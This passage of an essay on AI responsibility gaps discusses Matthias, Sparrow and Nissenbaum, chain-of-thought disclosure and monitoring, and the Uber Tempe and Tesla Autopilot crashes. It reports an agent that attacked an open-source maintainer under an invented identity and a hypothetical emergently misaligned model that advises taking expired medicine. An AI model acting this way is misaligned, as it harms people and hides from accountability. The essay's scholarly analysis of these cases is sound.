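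An audit that finds no hidden aim would not settle Ms Okafor's complaint either, because a model with good aims could still have used the wrong facts about her. The bank that refused everyone in the South district treated black applicants unfairly even though its network did not aim to discriminate. Ms Okafor needs to know which facts about her changed the result.

Showing everyone a model's full reasoning might also make that reasoning less informative. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend full disclosure, because it would put companies under pressure to train models to write reasoning that looks safe and avoids legal trouble. Companies have other reasons to withhold the reasoning, since competitors could use it to train their own models and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

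Davies and Bearman propose giving only qualified outsiders access to the full reasoning, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the companies. Several developers have already shared raw chains of thought with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in a pilot assessment. Davies and Bearman also want developers to publish five indicators, including how readable the reasoning is, how well it reflects what the model computed and how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish some, but none publishes all five. The companies use different tests and mostly private data, so outsiders have difficulty checking the results or comparing companies.

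Access for qualified outsiders could help Ms Okafor indirectly, much like the CJEU's procedure for trade secrets, in which a court or authority sees what the applicant may not. A regulator could read the full reasoning behind her refusal, rerun her file with a different neighbourhood or a larger deposit, and tell her in plain language what changed the result. But Davies and Bearman designed their proposal to let outsiders check whether a model can be monitored for dangerous behaviour. To investigate a single refused loan, a regulator would need separate powers, the bank's records and the exact version of the model used to assess her application.

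## Matthias's argument that learning machines leave nobody responsible

An investigator who can explain exactly why a machine caused harm may still be unable to say who is to blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that when a machine learns, sometimes nobody is to blame for the harm it causes. He treats moral and legal responsibility together. He thinks societies must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

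### The argument and its premises

His reasoning has four steps:

1. People are justly responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among alternatives.
2. The maker passes control to the operator through an operating manual, which specifies what the machine will do in normal use.
3. When a machine learns during use, its behaviour comes to depend on experiences that the maker could not predict and the manual could not describe.
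4. Neither maker nor operator then has enough control, so it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible.

The manual need not be printed. Everybody knows how a candle behaves, so someone who burns down his house while using one is responsible himself. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

Matthias also needs a reason not to treat the harm as an ordinary accident. He describes a technician on Earth who steers a Mars vehicle by radio, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. During a sandstorm, the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias accepts that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss through taxes or insurance, as with other accidents. He seems to treat learning machines differently mainly because their fast-growing use would make harms without a culprit common, which makes the responsibility gap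 a matter of degree.

### Four machines

In another version of the Mars example, the vehicle navigates by itself. After crossing a stretch of ground, it stores a video image with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and it uses these records to judge similar-looking ground. It still drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to go there, and the programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the decision rested on records the vehicle collected on Mars.

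A lift in an office tower learns the building's traffic by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but it could not have predicted this wait.

A program looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images in rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. Its programmer has made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also makes false alarms more common, and a healthy patient receives a frightening and expensive diagnosis. The program is meant for places without a doctor who could check every result.

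The last machine is an imagined improvement on AIBO, Sony's robot dog. It learns that galloping saves battery power, gallops around a flat and injures a small child. Matthias asks why the manufacturer, or the parents who switched it on, should be responsible.

### From coder to creator

Matthias thinks programmers have gradually changed from coders into creators of "software organisms". A coder writes every instruction and can explain it, so she is responsible for every error. A programmer who builds an expert system out of logical rules no longer determines the order in which the computer applies them, but she can still read and correct each rule. With a neural network, she has no rules to read and has to infer from tests what the network has learned. If the network goes on learning in use, her test results go out of date. In genetic programming, random variation and selection produce the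 program itself, so she no longer even chooses its structure. An agent acts where she cannot see it, so she may hear of a fault too late to step in.

Matthias stresses that a system that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes. In one common method, the lift would take a random action in, say, 1% of its decisions to test whether something works better than its usual choice. With 2,000 decisions a day, it would run about 20 experiments, and some would go badly. Without these experiments, it could not adapt when a week-long conference filled the 34th floor.

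But the manufacturer chose the 1%. It could also have added an ordinary written rule that sends the nearest lift to anyone who has waited five minutes. Sony could have limited how fast the dog runs indoors. Makers who cannot predict a machine's choices can often still restrict them, and Matthias's lift and dog examples are persuasive partly because the makers in them have not done so.

### Models whose weights stay fixed

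Most current models do not learn in use the way the lift does. A language model's weights stay fixed after training, whatever its users write. Developers can therefore test the same model that people use, and investigators can run it again on the input that led to a harm. The maker of such a model cannot say, as the lift's manufacturer can, that the product changed after it left the factory. (A customer who fine-tunes the model does change it, but a developer can test the result before anyone uses it.)

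Two of Matthias's examples do not depend on weights that change during use. The cancer program would make the same errors if its training had ended before the sale. The Mars vehicle learns by adding records to a database, much as a present-day agent saves notes from earlier tasks and reads them before the next one. Such an agent's behaviour can drift even if its weights stay fixed. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) cites a security analysis of OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, that covers both tampering with its stored memory and drift in its goals.

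Matthias's premise about manuals is the one that applies best to fixed models, which don't learn during use. No manual can list how a language model will respond to every request, and a developer's published tests give rates of behaviour, from which a user can infer little about the next answer. Matthias's argument therefore still applies to fixed models, but as an argument about how unpredictable a model is in any single case. Learning during use is only one cause of that unpredictability.

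### What Matthias concedes

In a footnote, Matthias grants that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling learning lifts if the manual does not properly warn of their dangers. He adds that there may have been no safe alternative, and concludes that modern societies cannot do without learning machines. His conclusion is plausible for diagnosis in a region without pathologists, but much less so for lifts, which carried people for over a century without machine learning.

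In another footnote, he grants that makers can predict performance statistically. They might know, for example, that 97% of lifts come within 1% of their best performance. He says this does not guarantee against errors and so does not usefully answer the question of responsibility.

The cancer program shows how much this dismissal leaves out. Suppose 10,000 people take the test and 100 of them have lung cancer. The program detects 99 of these and wrongly reports cancer in 10% of the healthy people, which is 990. Ten out of eleven positive results are then wrong. The programmer cannot tell which ones, but she knows the proportion, and she accepted it when she set the program's threshold. Without predicting any individual error, she can warn patients that most positive results are wrong and explain that she accepted this because a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm that a second test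 can correct. The maker can likewise compensate those who suffer.

Matthias's concessions therefore leave answerability and liability largely intact. They remove only blame for the particular error, and a programmer who chose the threshold well and warned everyone may not deserve that blame.

### Control before the harm

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, argues that people can be responsible for events they set in motion and can no longer control. Its example is a driver who knows that he has epilepsy, sets out anyway, has a seizure and seriously injures a cyclist. His lack of control during the seizure does not seem to excuse him. People are responsible if they caused the harm, decided freely, and knew or should have known the risk. By this standard, the owner of a self-driving car that hits a cyclist is responsible, because owners know that such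 accidents happen. The chapter accepts that a gap in responsibility may remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm.

Matthias could reply that the driver did have control when he decided to drive. This would defend his first premise, but makers and owners also have control when they decide to sell a machine or switch it on, so it would no longer follow that nobody is responsible.

The handbook chapter's own standard seems too strict, though. Every driver knows that driving can kill, but nobody blames a careful driver when a child runs out from between parked cars. The man with epilepsy is to blame because the risk he took was unreasonable. Unless the standard is limited to unreasonable risks, it would also make it easy to blame whoever is nearest the machine, as has happened to human supervisors of automated cars. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*,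 deny that responsibility gaps exist and ask instead whether a machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. They argue that some harms are blameless and that blame for the rest falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators.

### Weapons without a culprit

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. If a pilot had done this, it would be a war crime. Sparrow considers whether the designers, the commanding officer or the machine itself would be responsible. The designers may have warned that it would sometimes attack the wrong target. The officer did not choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense if it cannot suffer. Matthias thinks that societies will keep their learning machines despite the responsibility gap, but Sparrow concludes that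 armies should not use such weapons, because a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

Sparrow's main reason is that soldiers show enemies no respect, treating them "like vermin", if they kill them without anyone accepting responsibility for the decision. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, replies that the usual rules of war concern whether an attack targets civilians, does disproportionate harm or does more harm than necessary. A weapon could comply with all three even if nobody was responsible for its actions. Königs adds that armies can show respect in other ways, above all by killing fewer civilians. If autonomous weapons helped them do so, Königs would consider saving those lives more important than showing respect by accepting responsibility.

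Sparrow also worries that commanders who cannot be prosecuted will fight more brutally. But the commander in his example may still be responsible. If tests had shown that the aircraft could not recognise a surrender, a commander who sent it where soldiers were likely to surrender would have acted recklessly, even though he did not choose the target.

### When a gap could arise

Königs makes the same point about civilian machines. Königs imagines an engineer who sends out a vehicle she can neither control nor predict, without trying to reduce the risk, and the vehicle injures bystanders. She is to blame for her carelessness, and the vehicle's autonomy does not excuse her. Responsibility gaps could therefore arise only where everyone took reasonable care, and Königs challenges those who believe in gaps to describe the circumstances in which one would arise.

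Emergent misalignment may provide a case in which nobody is responsible. Suppose that in 2024 a company trained a model to write insecure code so that its security staff could practise finding flaws. The company tested the model thoroughly on programming. A bored employee asked the model for something to do, and it suggested taking expired medicine. She took some and was poisoned. Nobody was careless by the standards of the time, but the company could not use that excuse today. If responsibility gaps depend on blameless ignorance, research can close them one at a time, although each new kind of failure may open another.

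This seems different from an unforeseeable side effect of a carefully tested drug, because a colleague who gave the same advice would be to blame, though some people would call both misfortunes. By the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition, a responsibility gap exists only if a person who had done the same thing would have been responsible. Königs objects that whether the person would have been responsible depends on details the definition leaves open, such as what the colleague knew about the medicine.

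Königs also argues that gaps would do little harm. No gap arises when someone has been careless, so careless people still face blame, claims for damages and punishment. This gives people a reason to keep taking care, which the usual worry is that they would stop doing if they could escape blame.

This reply leaves out the harm that remains after everyone has taken care. Suppose a company's delivery robots are carefully built and run but still injure one person per million trips. If the company expands from 1 million trips a year to 50 million, the robots will injure about 50 people a year instead of one, and the threat of blame for carelessness gives the company no reason to consider the 49 additional injuries. Strict liability would give it a reason, because it would have to pay for every injury.

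Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes as little sense as a calamity that bothers nobody. Königs had anticipated a similar objection. If the word "gap" implies that someone ought to be responsible, he would say there are no gaps. So he and Champagne disagree partly about what the word means.

Daniel Tigard (2021) also denies that learning machines create a distinct gap. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, describe his alternative as forward-looking corrective responsibility. On such a view, the important question after the lift strands someone is who must correct it, and the manufacturer can do that whether or not it deserves blame. Correcting the lift protects the next passenger, but it doesn't give the executive who missed his meeting the explanation or compensation he may also want.

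### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four things that can be missing, of which blame is only one.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone to blame for a wrong | An avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to one another | A doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis to her patient |
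| Public accountability | Public officials' ability to explain their actions to citizens | A government that bases decisions on a private company's system |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the ability or will to fulfil it | Engineers who look only at the technical benefits |

In their view, Matthias discusses only culpability. Even if Königs is right that someone is usually to blame, there is a gap in answerability when a loan officer cannot tell Ms Okafor why the bank refused her a loan, though the officer may have done nothing blameworthy. A gap in active responsibility can exist without a gap in culpability, because engineers who ignore their duty to prevent harm are often to blame for ignoring it.

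Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise Matthias and Sparrow as "fatalists" who present the problem as insoluble, and others as "deflationists" who dismiss it. They also warn against expecting explainable AI or new liability laws to solve it on their own. They propose "meaningful human control", which means designing machines and the organisations around them to respond to the relevant human reasons and suit the abilities of the people in charge. This would address more of what the table lists than a new law on damages would, but they only sketch how to do it.

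### The wish to punish and the offer to answer

In 2016, the philosopher John Danaher described a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody deserves the punishment. As Königs notes, Danaher thinks that mere negligence does not justify retribution, so this wish would remain partly unsatisfied even if an engineer had been careless. Danaher fears that people will lose trust in the law or look for a scapegoat.

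Königs replies that the law should not cater to a desire for retribution, and that punishing careless people to deter others might satisfy the public anyway. This is a reasonable view of what courts should do, but Danaher is also predicting how people will behave, and an angry public may still pick a scapegoat.

Trystan Goetze (2022) proposes that people can take responsibility without being at fault, which Tibebu and Shemtaga describe as vicarious responsibility based on "moral entanglement". For example, a father might apologise and pay when his daughter breaks a neighbour's window. He did nothing wrong, but her actions are connected to his life in a way that a stranger's are not. Developers could similarly take responsibility for what their machines do.

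Kiener (2022) asks whether people can close responsibility gaps at will in this way. They surely can for some kinds of responsibility. The bank director who promised to compensate wrongly refused applicants acquired a duty to pay by making the promise, and a developer can likewise undertake to investigate and explain every harm. But people cannot become blameworthy just by accepting blame. A manager who confesses to a crime she did not commit does not become guilty of it. Voluntary responsibility also depends on goodwill, which victims can count on least when the damages are large.

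### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Eight years before Matthias, Helen Nissenbaum gave another explanation of why nobody answers for the harm computers do. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, whose authors include Nissenbaum, apply her four barriers to machine learning:

- **Many hands.** So many people contribute to a system that it is hard to find out whose fault caused the harm. Developers now often build on models that another company trained for general purposes, which adds the other company's many hands to their own.
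- **"Bugs".** Developers present errors as an inevitable hazard of programming.
- **The computer as scapegoat.** People blame the machine, although a machine can no more be at fault than the bullet in a shooting.
- **Ownership without liability.** Companies keep the rights to their software but disclaim responsibility for it in the terms of use.

Matthias argues that nobody is blameworthy, whereas Nissenbaum argues that somebody usually is, but nobody steps forward and the victim cannot tell who it is. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* illustrates the difference with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had also made mistakes. It is hard to say how much blame each of them deserves, but that does not mean nobody deserves any.

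On this reading, the manufacturer in Matthias's lift example relies on two of the excuses that Nissenbaum criticised. It says that errors are unavoidable in a system that learns, which is the excuse about bugs. It also says that the lift changed its own program, which makes the computer the scapegoat. Both statements are true, but neither explains why the lift had no limit on waiting times.

Cooper and colleagues think that machine learning has made the excuse about bugs more convincing, because some error is inherent in a statistical method. They imagine a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its developers can say they expected the errors if it performs as promised, and call the shortfall a bug if it does worse. To rule out both excuses, someone would have to decide in advance which error rate is acceptable and who must act when the detector exceeds it. Standards of care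 can settle both questions, and a bug once considered inevitable can count as negligence when better tools exist to prevent it.

Nguyen and colleagues object that better standards cannot remove every obstacle, because some combinations of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible "regardless of effort" unless the combination changes. They drew on 15 publications and 27 interviews with AI professionals to identify 20 conditions that produce this result, and they found 17 of them in OpenClaw. In the incident they examined, an OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of an open-source project who had rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify its operator.

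This part of the case fits Nissenbaum's account better than Matthias's, because the operator existed but was hidden. If a platform had required operators to register, the maintainer would have had someone to hold responsible. Nguyen and colleagues also chose OpenClaw partly because of the incident, so their 17 conditions are weak evidence of how common such arrangements are.

### A gap of the second order

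Formal work on responsibility gaps requires an exact definition, but philosophers do not agree on one. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the current concept is defective and that two narrower ones should replace it: epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.

In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) count someone as responsible for a bad outcome if they could have guaranteed that it would not happen, whatever the others did afterwards. Suppose 15 kg of a pollutant is enough to kill the fish in a river. Factory A decides whether to dump 20 kg, and then factory B, knowing A's choice, decides whether to dump 20 kg of its own. If A dumps, the fish die, but nobody is responsible by this definition. A could not have guaranteed the fish's survival, because B might have dumped even if A had not. B could not have saved them either,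 because A had already dumped enough to kill them.

However, A could have avoided this gap by not dumping, because B would then have had the power to save the fish and would have been responsible for killing them. Jiang and Naumov call A's responsibility for the gap second-order responsibility. With more factories, there can be a second-order gap, in which nobody is responsible for the first gap, and so on. They prove that if n agents each decide once, in a known sequence, somebody is always responsible at some order up to n. They also prove that checking whether responsibility up to order d closes the gap belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe gets harder as d increases.

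The theorem does not refute Matthias, because the definition ignores what people know. Suppose a manufacturer decides whether to sell the lift, an owner decides whether to install it, and the lift then strands someone. The manufacturer could have guaranteed that this would not happen by not selling the lift, and the owner by not installing it. Both are therefore responsible under the definition, and there is no gap even of the first order. Matthias's gap appears only when we add his requirement that responsible people must have been able to foresee what the machine would do.

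### The claimed impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga do include foresight. They claim to prove that for some groups of people and AI agents, no division of responsibility among the members can be legitimate. A legitimate division gives each member a share, under four conditions:

1. Members have a share only if their actions affected the outcome.
2. No member's share is larger than the probability that the outcome had, given what the member did and knew.
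3. At least one share reaches a fixed minimum.
4. The shares add up to 1.

The theorem concerns loops of people and AI agents in which each member's output influences the next. Tibebu and Shemtaga give each AI agent one number between 0 and 1 for how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and another for how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. They multiply the two numbers for each agent and call the smallest product in the loop Λ. They argue that for certain outcomes of the loop, no member's foresight can exceed 1 − Λ. In a loop of n members, the shares of responsibility then add up to at most n(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 whenever Λ > 1 − 1/n. With three members and Λ = 0.7, the total is at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

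The proof relies on three assumptions, and real systems may violate each of them. The first is that every AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of following human wishes and acting on its own. Tibebu and Shemtaga admit that this is less natural for some networks, and they offer a weaker substitute. The second is that members can foresee an outcome if and only if they can affect it, which is false of a monitor that predicts a harm but cannot intervene. The third is that the members' reactions to one another settle into a stable state, which excludes groups of agents that set off runaway cascades.

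A more serious flaw is that the limit on foresight ignores base rates. Suppose a trading system loses money on 95 days out of 100. Its supervisor can foresee a loss with a probability of about 0.95 even if she cannot predict any individual trade, so a high Λ does not reduce her foresight to 1 − Λ. An inequality in the paper's appendix includes the base rate, but the limit used in the theorem omits it, so the theorem does not hold in general.

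The four conditions also conflict where no AI is involved. If a man fires into a crowd with a 30% chance of hitting someone, and hits a bystander, condition 2 limits his share of responsibility to at most 0.3, but condition 4 requires it to be 1 because nobody else affected the outcome. This contradicts Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that a legitimate division always exists where there is no loop.

Condition 4 should be given up, because blame is not a fixed quantity that people divide. Two people who push a third off a roof together can each be fully to blame, and courts can hold each of several defendants liable for an entire harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions, and they accept that the impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome.

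None of their three imagined worked examples reaches the threshold, which is about 0.667 for a loop of three. Λ is 0.175 in the hospital and 0.621 in the trading firm, and the government office has no loop. The trading firm crosses the threshold only when they make its agents more autonomous. They also tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups but calculated the results from the theorem's own formulas, so the test shows only that the model is consistent with itself.

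Even if the limit on foresight were correct, Matthias's gap could open far below the threshold, because the four conditions allow AI agents to hold shares of responsibility. The hospital's loop has one physician and two AI agents. With Λ at 0.175, the physician could bear at most 82.5% of the responsibility, and the software would have to bear at least 17.5%. Anyone who thinks software cannot bear responsibility would conclude that nobody is responsible for the software's share.

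## Two fatal crashes and the blame placed on drivers

Matthias's argument concerns harms for which nobody is to blame. After two fatal crashes of partly automated cars in the United States, it was easy to blame the person in the driver's seat, but harder to settle how much responsibility belonged to the companies whose systems were steering. Prosecutors charged the driver in the first crash but not the company that employed her, while a jury assigned a third of the fault for the second crash to the manufacturer.

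### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo test car hit and killed her. Uber had fitted the car with an experimental driving system. An employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The table is based on *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates such accidents.

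| Seconds before impact | Herzberg's classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
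| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; steering around her is no longer possible |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the system plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never recognized that she was walking across the road. It predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the classification changed, so each new label made it treat Herzberg as a new object with no record of movement. It then treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes. It also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained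 its operators to watch for them and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

Engineers had not foreseen, or had not guarded against, how the rule that discarded Herzberg's earlier positions would affect a person whose classification kept changing. They could read the rule, and they changed it after the crash, so the opacity of neural networks had little to do with this failure.

Uber had also restricted emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. When the system detected an emergency, it waited one second before braking so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. If the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, the system did not brake hard, even to soften the impact.

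The system also could increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. It therefore needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum of 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds were left before the collision. Even if the car had started to brake at once within these limits, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s² each second that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at under 25 mph.

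The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off because the two sets of radars might interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its standard system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so its results may be too favourable. Uber solved the interference problem within nine months of the crash by changing its radars' frequency, which suggests it could have done so earlier.

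### The operator and her employer

Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She did so 23 times in the last three minutes, and again from six seconds to one second before the impact. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

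Her lawyers disputed part of this. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), they said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another. If so, she was still not watching the road, but reading work messages is easier to excuse than watching television.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. The NTSB does not assign blame, so this order is not a ranking of it, and US law bars the agency's reports from being used as evidence in lawsuits over damages.

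Uber contributed considerably to Vasquez's inattention. Its test cars had originally carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to record what the system did. About five months before the crash, Uber gave both tasks to one person. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's. The self-driving division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager.

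Uber had reason to expect trouble. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators using their phones and dismissed nine of them. Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022) reports that Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives five days before the crash and urged them to put the second operator back. Google had abandoned a similar arrangement in 2013, after employees who were supposed to supervise its cars typed on their phones and slept.

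People supervise machines badly when the machines rarely fail, an effect called automation complacency. Vasquez was on her 73rd trip around the route, and the better the system performed, the less reason she had to expect a failure. Uber, however, could estimate an average crash rate. Suppose its software mishandled a dangerous situation once every 10,000 miles, and the operator was looking away in one of every 100 such situations. There would then be one crash per million miles, or about one every 12 weeks at the 84,000 miles a week that Uber reported in late 2017. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that "the sequence of events was predictable except for the exact time and place".

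### The decision not to charge Uber

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had once worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so they passed the case to Yavapai County (Jones Day, 2019). Yavapai's chief prosecutor, Polk (2019), replied in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons, which is less explanation than US law requires from a bank that refuses someone a loan.

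One likely difficulty is that Uber's choices were spread among many people. One group switched off the Volvo's brakes, another removed the second operator, and supervisors neglected the recordings. It would be hard to show that any of them had been criminally negligent, which is an example of what Nissenbaum calls the problem of many hands. Vasquez's conduct was much more visible because a camera had filmed her looking down.

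Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame, while the prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only".

Uber did face some consequences. It stopped testing in Arizona and quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website. But because it settled, no court examined how much of the fault was Uber's.

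### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people who work with automated systems to the front of a car, which is designed to crumple in a crash to protect the people inside. When a system fails, a human with limited control over it absorbs the blame, which does not reach the system or its makers. The makers can use that person to avoid blame, much as Bostrom and Yudkowsky's bureaucrats use a machine.

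Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) illustrates the idea with airline pilots. Software controls a modern aircraft for most of a flight, but US regulations make the pilots responsible for the whole flight. An Observer column, *Moral crumple zones*, applies the same idea to Vasquez.

The concept implies both that the person had little control and that others wrongly shifted blame to her. The first part fits Vasquez only in a limited sense. She could have braked at any time, and two to four seconds are enough for an attentive driver to do so. But she could not easily stay attentive for hours to a car that almost never needed her to intervene. That difficulty makes a wandering mind excusable, but it is a weaker excuse for putting on a television show.

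The NTSB described how badly people supervise automation and also concluded that Vasquez caused the crash. The website Visual Expert argues that this is a contradiction, but a lapse can be common and still be a cause, and even a fault. The research on complacency mainly shows that her employer should have expected such lapses and taken precautions.

The second part fits better. Either an attentive operator or the Volvo's own brakes would probably have saved Herzberg, so both Vasquez's conduct and Uber's decisions contributed to her death, but only Vasquez was convicted. The crumple zone metaphor is accurate if it means that Vasquez bore blame that others should have shared, but misleading if it suggests that the person in the crumple zone must be innocent, because she deserved some of the blame.

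### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers within a lane and adjusts the car's speed to the traffic, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

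McGee had set the cruise control to 45 mph but overrode it by pressing the accelerator (CleanTechnica, 2025). He said that the car gave him no warning. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued him separately and settled (Fortune, 2025), then pursued Tesla.

They argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot badly and had failed to warn drivers properly of its dangers, which could be true even if McGee was also at fault. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes one alleged design defect, that drivers could switch Autopilot on where it was not designed to work, such as the road on which McGee crashed. Another alleged defect was that the system did too little to check whether drivers were paying attention. On this theory, a company that can foresee a misuse of its product must design against it where it reasonably can.

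Tesla replied that McGee alone had caused the crash. According to the legal study site Quimbee, it also pointed to warnings in the owner's manual and on the car's screen that told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed two other claims, about manufacturing and misrepresentation, but let a jury decide the claims about the design and the warnings. She reasoned that McGee's fault did not make him solely responsible, and noted that the warnings were hard to find in the manual. Matthias held that a maker uses the manual to transfer control, and with it responsibility, to the user. The ruling implies that a manual may not be enough if the maker knows that people will ignore it.

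In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports awards of $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. The first two sums are Tesla's third of about $129 million in compensation. Tesla alone owes the punitive damages, which is why it owes about $243 million in total despite bearing only a third of the fault.

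It also mattered that the victims were bystanders, since most earlier cases concerned drivers who had died while using Autopilot. Marquette Law School points out that if McGee had sued over his own injuries, the same division of fault would have left him with nothing in most states, because they refuse compensation to people who are mainly to blame for their own injuries. Tesla could therefore have paid nothing, even with the same design and the same contribution to the crash.

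### The verdict on appeal

In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that supports Tesla in the case, lists the appeal as pending.

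In July, several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of three states asked the court to reverse the verdict or order a new trial. Failing that, they want it to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation, the limit would be about $128 million.

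The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the court should not punish Tesla, partly because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But punitive damages depend on how bad the company's own conduct was, not on its share of responsibility for one crash. A company that knowingly sold a dangerous product could deserve punishment even if a careless driver bore most of the fault for a particular death. The foundation's other claim, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, would be a good reason to remove the award if the evidence supports it.

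The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that the verdict would create a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Companies do need to know in advance what the law requires. But if common practice were always good enough, no manufacturer would be at fault for a danger that all of them ignored.

The moral crumple zone fits this case less well than the first. McGee had more control than Vasquez, since he chose when to use Autopilot and his foot was on the accelerator, and he had not been hired to watch a machine for hours. He also did not take all the blame, because the jury examined the design and punished the company for it. The metaphor may apply better to the many earlier lawsuits over Tesla crashes, which, according to Fortune, often ended in dismissal or a settlement. If the Eleventh Circuit reverses the verdict, this case will look more like them.

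### How people divide blame

Jurors may tend to blame the human even when the machine was equally at fault. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Participants read about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could overrule the first, and either could be a human or a machine.

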